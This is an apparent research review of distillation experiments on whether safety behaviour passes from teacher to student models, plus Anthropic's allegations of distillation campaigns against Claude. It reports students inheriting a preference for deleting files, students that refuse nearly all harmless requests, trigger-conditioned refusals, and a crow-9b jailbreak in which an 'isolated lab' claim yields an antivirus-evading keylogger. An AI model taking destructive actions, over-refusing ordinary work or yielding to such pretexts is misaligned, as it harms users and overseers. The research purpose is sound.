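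A developer could hardly use this as a defence against a proprietary teacher, because finding divergence tokens requires a second version of the teacher with a different attitude to harm, and the next-word predictions of both versions.

### Rewriting the answers, or doing without them

Teachers' answers can be paraphrased without access to the teachers' predictions. Tang and Yen had each of the three starting models paraphrase the Qwen3-32B answers, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still more careful than the student of the other teacher. The paraphrases were often close to the originals. In Qwen2.5's paraphrases, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared, and about two-thirds were divergence tokens there too.

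The gap was smaller when students learned from their own paraphrases of the answers. Granite's gap was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers and 7.3 points when Granite rewrote them itself. Ministral's fell from 15.2 to 3.7 points. Putting answers into the student's own style may therefore remove more of the teacher's influence than a paraphrase by another model, although single runs aren't enough to confirm this. Fraser and colleagues similarly found that general damage to safety was much smaller when a model learned from its own answers.

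Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote all the answers and the teacher only scored them. Averaged over three runs, harm avoidance was 28.4% for the Qwen2.5 student with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For the Granite student, it was 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are less than half the size of those from teacher-written answers, but they show that a teacher can pass on an attitude without supplying any text. Granite divides text into different tokens from Qwen3-32B, so the researchers compared the two models' probabilities over short stretches of text where both models' tokens began and ended in the same places.

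Further safety training reduced the influence of the harm-accepting teacher without removing it. Tang and Yen compared students of the harm-accepting and the unmodified Qwen3-32B, applying direct preference optimization with 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe replies. The gap between the two students shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Refusals were much easier to change. The same training cut HarmBench compliance from 20.5% to 4.0% in the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher, and from 7.0% to 0.5% in the Granite student. A developer who checked only refusals after this training could easily think it had undone the teacher's influence.

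Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 replies from the same safety dataset instead raised HarmBench compliance to at least 60% in all four students and cut harm avoidance to below 8%. Training on o1-mini's supposedly safe replies also made students less safe.

### Teachers with weakened refusals

To find out whether refusals can pass through harmless data, researchers need teachers whose refusals differ. König and colleagues created such teachers by shifting the activations $h$ of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along the refusal direction $v$:

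$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses refusals. Each altered teacher answered about 1,000 harmless prompts, and a normal copy of the same model learned from the answers. The ratio compares how much the student's harmful compliance rose above its control's with how much the teacher's rose.

| $\alpha$ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio |
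|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Qwen students' refusals fell steadily as their teachers' did, but the Llama students hardly changed until their teacher complied with nearly everything. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training was more robust, though they did not test this.

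All these pairs stayed within one model family, as König and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not shift the teachers along a random direction as a control, so almost any disturbance of a teacher might make its answers unusual enough to weaken a student's refusals. This is a particular concern for Llama at the strongest setting, where 19% of the teacher's replies to the harmful test prompts were garbled.

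### Refusals that depend on a trigger

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) instead trained their teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with a trigger. The researchers then distilled the teachers into students of the same or smaller size, using ordinary instructions or number sequences. Each student came from the same model family as its teacher, as in the work by König and colleagues.

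Students that learned from the teacher's text did not measurably inherit its refusals. They refused an average of 1.72% of requests with a trigger, compared with 2.19% for the starting models. With logit distillation, in which students learn from the teacher's probabilities, the average was 20.47%. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a Gemma student distilled on ordinary instructions, with a trigger that combined common words from the training data ("name", "difference" and "many"). The same kind of student refused 41.5% of the time even when the trigger was "BadMagic", so the teacher's probabilities must have carried more information than its replies did.

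Teachers could pass on some of their training through text. When Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from a science test, students that learned from the teachers' replies unrelated to the test improved on it by an average of 4.8 points.

The two studies changed the teacher in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether text can transmit a change in refusals. Shifting activations along the refusal direction affects every reply, including replies to harmless prompts, while a triggered refusal affects a reply only when the trigger appears. A normal refusal policy is probably closer to a triggered refusal, because it has very little effect on harmless answers, such as one about photosynthesis. If so, a developer who collects only harmless answers from a proprietary model would get little of its refusal policy, whichever family the student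 belongs to. The comparison is imperfect because safety training may also change the tone of harmless answers, while a trigger is designed to leave them unchanged.

### Agents that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for hidden transfer in agents, which are models that act through software tools. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to solve problems by deleting files or accounts, then had it write 400 plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it, and trained students on the rest. They evaluated models on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the model could delete something or take a milder step like archiving it.

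A Llama student of the same size chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of cases, up from 1.2% before training. A control student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because the short plans had taught it to act without investigating. Much of the increase was therefore not a transferred preference. When agents could investigate before acting, the control fell to 5.1%, while the student of the deleting teacher stayed at 24.9%. The remaining difference is good evidence that the preference can transfer within a model family.

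Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students didn't inherit the rule at all. This matches the result for triggered refusals, although this teacher had learned its rule less thoroughly than the main teacher had learned to delete.

Only one pairing crossed model families, with the Llama teacher training a Qwen2.5-7B student. The student's rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% before training to an average of 25.5% after, but the three runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so the rate fell in one run. The average rise of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2 points that training on harmless plans alone added in the Llama control. Dang and colleagues trained no such control for Qwen, so the rise may be unrelated to the teacher's preference for deleting.

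## A small safety-trained teacher for larger Llama models

Most students trained on o1-mini's replies became less safe, although o1-mini was careful. *Can Native Safety Travel?*, by Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a more successful transfer. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, is a small open-weight model whose pretraining data included examples of refusals. With its help, Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters kept more of their refusals through later fine-tuning. It is less clear whether they also came to refuse the same requests as SafeLM.

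### Safety learned in pretraining

Safety pretraining puts lessons about harm into the pretraining text itself instead of leaving them until afterwards. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built SafeLM this way. They scored web documents for risk from 0 to 5 and added four kinds of material:

- Llama-3.1-8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as safer text with more context. In one example, a parent explains a photograph of a lynching to a child.
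- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why.
- The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B turned those dialogues into educational articles.
- A special tag, scattered through unsafe passages, marked them as potentially harmful.

Maini and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on raw web text. Keeping only documents with a score of 0 raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had seen too little about harmful subjects to handle them. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate to 33.6%, the dialogues to 25.1%, the articles to 20.0% and the tags to about 8%.

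The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from it, but its results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

### The student writes and SafeLM scores

Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student has written. Their first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a pretrained model of the same size and design as SafeLM but without the safety material. Training went as follows:

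1. The student took a prompt from SafeLM's safety texts and wrote two replies of up to 256 tokens each.
2. SafeLM computed its own next-token probabilities at every position in those replies.
3. The training reduced the reverse KL divergence between the two models, counting only the student's 16 likeliest tokens at each position.
4. In the same run, the student learned from ordinary instruction data, which included refusals of harmful requests.

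SafeLM's scores made up 70% of the loss, and the instruction data made up the other 30%. Before testing, every model in the comparison, including SafeLM, received the same safety training on that data.

One published example shows how replies to a HarmBench request for the best tools for scraping email addresses change during training. The initial model, here the instruction-tuned SmolLM2, offers a list. After 250 training steps, the student opens with "I'm sorry" but then gives information about popular tools, so the reply still counts as harmful. At step 500, it apologises, calls the topic sensitive and recommends nothing. At step 1,000, it says it can't provide such a list.

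The half-refusal at step 250, an apology followed by a list of tools, helps explain why the method might work. SafeLM's own refusals would be unlikely to include such a reply. On-policy training includes it because the student generated it, and SafeLM's probabilities can then make the list less likely and the apology more likely.

### Refusals that survived fine-tuning

Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K for one pass through the data. The table gives average harmful compliance on four tests before and after fine-tuning. General ability is the average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, common sense and maths, measured before the fine-tuning.

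| Model | Before | After | Rise (points) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, scores from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, text and probabilities from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, scores from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |

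After fine-tuning, the student trained on SafeLM's scores closed 0.67 of the gap between ordinary safety training and SafeLM itself. The student in the third row, which serves as a control, also wrote its own replies for a teacher to score, but its teacher had learned safety only after pretraining, and its refusals were no more durable than usual. So the benefit came from this particular teacher and not just from the procedure.

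The fourth row is the closest here to ordinary distillation. After the maths fine-tuning, that student did worse than the one with no distillation, although it had looked safer beforehand. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the student receiving no correction on passages like the half-refusal above. Consistent with this, training on scores of the student's own replies made certain harmful words much less likely than training on SafeLM's text did.

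However, the students differed in both training text and loss, since the one trained on SafeLM's text used forward instead of reverse KL. That student also had SafeLM's full probabilities, so its result reflects more information than a proprietary teacher's text would provide. Shang and colleagues ran this comparison only with SmolLM2.

Outside safety, SafeLM is a very weak model. It got 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%, and 21.1% on a common-sense test with five options. The student did not pick up this weakness, which makes sense because SafeLM scored only replies to safety prompts.

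The protection had limits. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the maths data with harmful questions and answers, the student complied with 51.0% of harmful requests in a different test, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful data, the two complied at about the same rate, while SafeLM complied with only 23.2% of requests.

### Matching tokens between SafeLM and Llama

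SafeLM and SmolLM2 divide text into the same tokens, but Llama models use a different vocabulary. For example, SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama-3.2-3B splits it into "ammon" and "ium". If training pairs the two models' tokens by position, every pair after that word compares different pieces of text.

Shang and colleagues solved this with GOLD, a method from Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025). GOLD groups tokens so that each group covers the same stretch of text in both models, then multiplies the probabilities within a group:

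$$p(\text{ammonium}) = p(\text{ammon}) \times p(\text{ium} \mid \text{ammon})$$

It then compares the two models' probabilities directly for tokens in both vocabularies. For the remaining tokens, it sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them by rank, regardless of what the tokens mean.

The Llama students, like SmolLM2, had only been pretrained before the experiment. The last column shows compliance after fine-tuning relative to a baseline of ordinary safety training.

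| Student and training | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SafeLM with tokens paired by position | 1.05% | 23.58% | −0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SafeLM with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, SafeLM with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 0.30 |

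The Llama students gained some of SafeLM's durability, though less than SmolLM2 did. General ability hardly changed for the 3B student and rose from 52.1% to 54.5% for the 8B student.

The evidence is stronger for the smaller Llama. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 990 test prompts. After fine-tuning, the 3B model given ordinary safety training complied with 166 of them, and the one taught by SafeLM complied with 105. For the 8B model, the counts were 130 and 104. The average gives a test with 50 prompts the same weight as one with 520, and nearly all of the 8B model's improvement in the average comes from that smaller test, where compliance fell from 14 prompts to 5. On JailbreakBench, the 8B model taught by SafeLM did slightly worse than its control. These seem to be single runs, and Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed and sampling alone can move such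 rates by several points.

SafeLM is also not fully independent of Llama, since Llama-3.1-8B generated much of its safety training text. The students' prompts came from the same text. A teacher whose safety training text came from another source might have had less effect on a Llama student.

Students whose vocabularies differ greatly from the teacher's could be harder to teach. Hugging Face tested GOLD on a number puzzle with a Qwen3-4B teacher. A Llama student, for which about 64% of the combined vocabulary matched, closed 58% of the gap to the teacher. A Gemma student with a 6% match closed only 1%, while a Qwen student with nearly the same vocabulary as the teacher closed 90%. These students differ in more than vocabulary, but the Gemma result suggests that GOLD may fail completely for some teacher-student pairs.

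Software bugs can also make transfer look weaker than it is. Until a fix in June 2026, Hugging Face's token-alignment code could put a whole reply into one group when only the student's tokenizer added an opening marker, as Llama 3's does. Distillation between vocabularies is difficult even with working code. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) calls it a largely unsolved problem and proposes comparing the models byte by byte instead.

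Shang and colleagues also tried a Qwen2.5 model that handles images. After fine-tuning on science questions, its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 8.8% with SafeLM and to 33.3% with ordinary safety training. The student trained with SafeLM also trained on extra general image data, so SafeLM may not account for the whole difference.

### What the Llama students inherited

These results measure how well a model keeps its refusals, not which requests it refuses. Before fine-tuning, SafeLM and all the students complied with fewer than 3% of the harmful requests, so there are almost no disagreement prompts. The 3B student with SafeLM's help was slightly further from SafeLM than its control was (1.70% against 0.55%), though the difference is only about six prompts.

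All the students learned from the same refusal examples, so the simplest explanation is that those examples taught them what to refuse and SafeLM made that training harder to undo. An experiment with the loss supports part of this. After fine-tuning, the 3B student's compliance rose by 18.2 points with ordinary safety training only, by 13.5 when Shang and colleagues dropped the instruction data from the distillation run and used SafeLM's scores alone, and by 9.9 with the mixture. SafeLM's scores alone therefore gave a little over half of the benefit, and the rest depended on having refusal and instruction examples in the same run.

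The email-scraping request is a rare disagreement prompt. SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training listed three tools, while SafeLM and the student with SafeLM's scores both refused. This is consistent with a transferred policy, but it is one chosen example. The student might also have become more cautious in general, and Shang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

A better test would start with borderline requests that SafeLM and an ordinarily safety-trained Llama treat differently. The distilled Llama would generate new replies to these requests before any maths fine-tuning. If its decisions matched SafeLM's, it would have inherited some of SafeLM's policy. If they matched the other Llama's but its refusals lasted longer during fine-tuning, it would have inherited only the durability of SafeLM's refusals.

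### A teacher that refuses almost everything

A student can become safer under a teacher without copying the teacher's choices about which requests to refuse. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made the teachers by copying each student and adding the refusal direction to the copy's activations at every token. The teachers refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions. One would not say who Larry Page is, and another declined to explain how to clean a showerhead.

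The students wrote replies to 100 harmful prompts. The training compared teacher and student on only 50 tokens, chosen because the added direction made them more likely, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". After training, the students refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the harmless instructions, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before.

For the Qwen3-4B student, average harmful compliance fell from 2.87% to 0.91%, with the teacher at 0.07%. Its share of the gap closed was

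$$g_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{0.91 - 2.87}{0.07 - 2.87} = 0.70 \qquad g_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{3.98 - 2.24}{98.39 - 2.24} = 0.02$$

The student moved most of the way to its teacher's behavior on harmful requests but barely changed on harmless ones. The Llama students changed less, with a harmful share of 0.23 for the 3B model and 0.06 for the 8B model.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of this, because the teacher never scored a reply to a harmless request. The small set of tokens may have helped too, but Li and colleagues compared their method with an all-token version on maths and coding, not on over-refusal. Their harmless instructions were also far from borderline, so the test could have missed a student that had become too cautious about medicines or locks. Each teacher was an altered copy of its student, so the experiment didn't directly test distillation between model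 families.

### Refusal rates during training

In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin tracked refusals of harmful and harmless requests throughout on-policy distillation from a Qwen3-8B teacher to a Qwen3-1.7B student. They used about 6,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmful, and each prompt included an instruction to refuse if the model considered the request unsafe.

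When the loss compared the models one token at a time, the student became more like its teacher, refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. But when the loss treated each reply as a whole, the student refused nearly all the harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them.

The reason is that a whole-reply loss rewards openings after which the two models will agree. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once a reply has begun with an apology, there is little left to disagree about. A helpful answer can continue in many ways. Strauss and colleagues proved that, for the token at any given position, the whole-reply loss acts as if the teacher's probability $q(v)$ for token $v$ were

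$$\bar{q}(v) \propto q(v)\, e^{-D(v)}$$

where $D(v)$ is the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations after that token. Suppose a teacher opens with a refusal 10% of the time, and that $D$ is 1 after a refusal and 6 after an answer. The student then trains towards a teacher that seems to refuse about 94% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mostly helpful teacher could produce a student that refuses almost everything.

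The same thing happened with a Gemma student and teacher, and with the Qwen models when they reasoned before replying. In one case the student refused to answer a question about removing computer viruses, even after concluding in its reasoning that the question was safe.

Shang and colleagues describe their supervision as token by token, so their students should have avoided the worst of this effect. Another finding from Strauss and colleagues may explain why SafeLM's scores worked better alongside written refusals. Reverse KL and the measure that GOLD used for shared tokens are both slow to raise the probability of words that a student almost never uses. A pretrained Llama may rarely open with a refusal, and the instruction data would supply those openings directly. This is a guess, because Strauss and colleagues showed this slowness with the names of new programming functions, not with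 refusals.

All their pairs came from one family, and they report only overall rates, which can't show whether student and teacher refuse the same requests.

### When the teacher returns only text

A model available only through a proprietary API can't replace SafeLM as the teacher, because these APIs don't normally score text that a student wrote. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL* explains that reverse KL over a limited set of tokens needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's most likely tokens. For the SmolLM2 student, that meant up to 16 probabilities at each of 256 positions, or up to 4,096 for one reply.

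A developer could still have the student write the replies and prompt the proprietary model to judge, in text, whether each one should have been a refusal. Those verdicts could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. They could also identify requests to refuse, and the student could then write the refusals in its own words, as in Lee and colleagues' ThinkSafe. Both approaches would rely on the teacher's stated judgement, which might differ from how it responds when someone makes the request. A third option is to use the proprietary model's text for general abilities and an open-weight model such as SafeLM for safety. The proprietary teacher would then have little influence on the student's refusals.

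Shang and colleagues leave transfer without token probabilities to future work, so it isn't known whether refusals learned that way would survive later fine-tuning. A single judgment of a whole reply carries much less information than a score for every token, but losing the token scores may matter less when teacher and student come from different families. On Hugging Face's number puzzle, token-level distillation did about twice as well as reinforcement learning when the student shared its teacher's vocabulary, but only 20% better when their vocabularies differed.

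## Models said to be built on Claude's outputs

Developers who want to copy Claude have to work from its text, and Anthropic alleges that several Chinese companies have collected enormous amounts of it. The resulting models are the best-known cases of distillation from a proprietary teacher, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because outsiders don't know what data they were trained on or how they would have behaved without Claude's text.

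### The allegations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

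| Company and models | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |
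| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

These counts are not the sizes of training sets. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected, according to Anthropic, while SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers. Still, the amount of text available was large. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and DeepSeek used only about 800,000 samples to make all six R1-Distill models.

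Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this, but US agencies have made similar accusations. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and another developer, StepFun, in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026).

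Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before Anthropic had released any of these models, and Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek could have used the four models' outputs to train later versions of R1 and V3, but not the original R1, whose outputs were used to train the R1-Distill models.

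DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the allegations to anxiety about technological hegemony and called distillation a common industry technique. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned in September of countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

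### Changing versions of the safeguard claim

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that US companies build. By September, it was stating that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". A month later, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it wrote that companies had released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

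The September claim is about the effect of training and the October claim is about what developers release, so either can be true without the other. If a student learned all of Claude's refusals and its developer then trained them away, the October claim would be true and the September claim false. If the student learned none of them but its developer added good safety training, the September claim would be true and the October claim false. The Frontier Model Forum is more careful than either, warning only that copying a model's abilities need not copy its safety measures.

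Anthropic's September account of distillation includes no refusal rates to support the claim. It does describe research on abilities, which found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges collected from the frontier model contain little about those subjects.

Harmless text could plausibly pass on dangerous abilities but no caution, because a model's reasoning shows in nearly everything it writes, while its refusals show mainly when someone asks for something it won't do. This fits the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, in which student models learned from a teacher's text without picking up refusals that depended on a trigger. It fits less well with Tang and Yen's results, in which student models did pick up an attitude to risk from science answers. Anthropic's claim is therefore more plausible for refusals than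 for every kind of caution.

### How Claude's refusals could get lost

Anthropic reports that the campaigns targeted coding, data analysis, reasoning and the use of software tools, so most collectors probably wanted answers that Claude had no reason to refuse. A student model could be trained on millions of such answers without a single example of Claude refusing a dangerous request.

Some of the traffic was less selective. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude. Real users' requests vary widely, so Claude may well have refused some of these. Naseh and colleagues needed only ten censored replies among 1,000 samples to teach a student model to censor most questions on one subject, so even a few refusals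 could affect a model trained on these exchanges if the refusals were similar and the developer kept them.

A developer that trains on Claude's outputs might not keep the refusals. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data and that Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers. It doesn't report that either company removed refusals, but a filter meant to select useful answers would tend to remove them.

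Developers can also avoid refusals by choosing a different teacher. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to distill cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they considered their safeguards weaker. They used the other company's model to solve security problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

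A student model can't acquire some of Claude's safeguards by imitating its replies. These include classifiers that block requests, which are separate programs, as well as account bans and identity checks. For these measures, the September claim is true almost by definition, even if the student copies every refusal that Claude writes. A fair test of whether Claude's own refusals transfer would compare the student with Claude running without its classifiers. Anthropic could run this comparison, but outsiders generally can't.

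Defences against distillation could change the training text further. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, and Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning. A student model trained on altered replies might learn refusals, or failures to refuse, that Claude doesn't show ordinary customers. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%, which could also change the mix of subjects in the remaining data.

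Finally, the new developer has its own refusal policy. In the campaign that Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. In that case, DeepSeek decided what its model should avoid and used Claude's wording to do it. A model trained this way could deflect, in Claude's style, questions that Claude would normally answer.

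DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. These rewards could affect a student model's refusals without giving it any of Claude's text to imitate, but whether it refused more or less would depend on the criteria. If they rewarded only correct code, for example, Claude's standards for dangerous requests might have little effect on the student.

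A company that wanted Claude's refusals could try to collect them on purpose. Results from o1-mini suggest this wouldn't be simple, since most of the student models trained on its replies to sensitive prompts became less safe. Anthropic may be right that its safeguards rarely carry over to models trained on Claude's outputs, but that could be because whoever collected the outputs didn't seek the safeguards, training failed to pass them on, or the new developer replaced them.

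### Kimi K2.5's lower refusal rate

Tests of released models give the October claim some support. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that training on Claude's outputs made Kimi refuse less often.

Suppose that Claude refuses 80% of some set of dangerous requests and Kimi refuses 40%. If Kimi would have refused 20% without Claude's text, the share of the gap closed is

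$$g = \frac{40 - 20}{80 - 20} \approx 0.33$$

and distillation made it safer. If Kimi would have refused 60%, the share is

$$g = \frac{40 - 60}{80 - 60} = -1$$

and distillation made it less safe. If it would have refused 40% anyway, distillation had no effect. These numbers are invented, but in all three cases a tester would see the same final models and the same 40-point difference.

Telling whether Claude's text changed how often Kimi K2.5 refuses would require the refusal rate of a version trained in the same way but without that text, and Moonshot may never have made one. An earlier Kimi wouldn't be a clean substitute, partly because Moonshot could have changed its own safety training between versions. The NSA, CISA and FBI also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Their account of Moonshot doesn't mention K2.5, so it doesn't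 establish how much of that model's training text came from Claude.

Kimi's responses to requests that the possible teachers handle differently would be better evidence of where its refusal policy came from than its overall refusal rate. If Kimi consistently handled requests as Claude does where GPT 5.2 does not, Claude would be a more plausible source of the policy. Even then, Moonshot might have chosen similar rules independently.

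Testers would also need to be sure which model was replying. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sometimes served Claude's answers to customers who had asked for Kimi, so anyone who tests Kimi through Moonshot's service could measure Claude's refusals by mistake. Testers can avoid this by running the released weights.

### An anecdote about crow-9b

Hobbyists and small developers also train open models on Claude's text. The starting model is often public, which makes it much easier to compare the model before and after training. For example, crow-9b is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Rork (2026) compared the two models in a March blog post. Joe Rork, who runs a consulting firm, wrote the post with the Claude model.

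Rork began the test by asking for software that secretly records what someone types. Rork then asked for a working version that antivirus programs would miss, and finally claimed to be using an isolated lab. Crow-9b refused weakly at first, partly complied with the second request, and wrote a working program after the claim about the lab. Qwen3.5-9B refused throughout, even when Rork tried several other arguments.

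The difference is large, but it comes from one tester who used three main prompts and apparently held one conversation per model. The post describes the prompts as identical, although it also shows that Qwen received different follow-ups. Rork's firm sells a system for deploying AI agents under external controls, and the post uses the result to argue for that approach.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Rork conclude that crow-9b never had any safety alignment, because its training data consisted of reasoning, code and analysis. This doesn't follow if crow-9b started from the same Qwen3.5-9B they tested, since that model clearly could refuse. Training would then have weakened an existing refusal policy. The conclusion would make more sense if crow-9b's developer had started from a version of Qwen that had only been pretrained.

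The study also didn't train a student on similar answers from another source. Training on harmless data from almost any source can weaken a model's refusals, so Qwen might also have refused less often after training on code written by another model.

Qwen3.5-9B, the starting model, may itself have been trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted came after Rork's test, so they can't have shaped the model he used. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Alibaba was already distilling Claude models in late 2025. If some of that text went into Qwen3.5-9B, the firmer of the two models was also partly built on Claude's outputs. Its refusals may owe more to Alibaba's safety training than to Claude, but they would still show that a model distilled without permission can have working safeguards.

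Rork received a reply from Crow-9b that named Google as its trainer, but neither its starting model nor its teacher came from Google. A model's account of its own origins is weak evidence unless other facts support it, which is why it was useful evidence when an R1-Distill student identified itself as DeepSeek-R1.

There seems to be no larger published test comparing community models trained on Claude's text with their starting models. A tester could download several students and their exact starting models, give them the same harmful and borderline requests, and collect several replies to each. This would show how refusals changed. Showing whether Claude's text had any special effect would take more work, because the tester would also have to train control students on comparable answers from another model.

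### Identifying a teacher by comparison

A more reliable way to investigate a model's origins is to measure how predictable it finds another model's writing. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this by comparing the suspected student $S$ with a reference model $R$, usually an earlier model from the same line. If candidate teacher $k$ writes reply $y_k$ to prompt $x$, its score is

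$$f_k = \ell_R(x,y_k) - \ell_S(x,y_k)$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token, which is lower when a model finds the text more predictable. The best candidate is the one whose text became most predictable between the reference and the student.

The score compares the student with a reference model because some teachers write text that every model predicts well. Suppose teacher A's replies have a loss of 1.0 under the reference and 0.6 under the student, while teacher B's have losses of 0.5 and 0.4. The student predicts B's text better, but A has the higher score, 0.4 against 0.1, because the loss on A's text fell more after training.

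Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on students they had trained themselves, using Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B as teachers. They kept the 19 students whose maths scores had improved. The comparison identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. The student's loss without the reference identified the right teacher for only two of Llama's seven students and for none of the others. In another test with a small Qwen student, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers.

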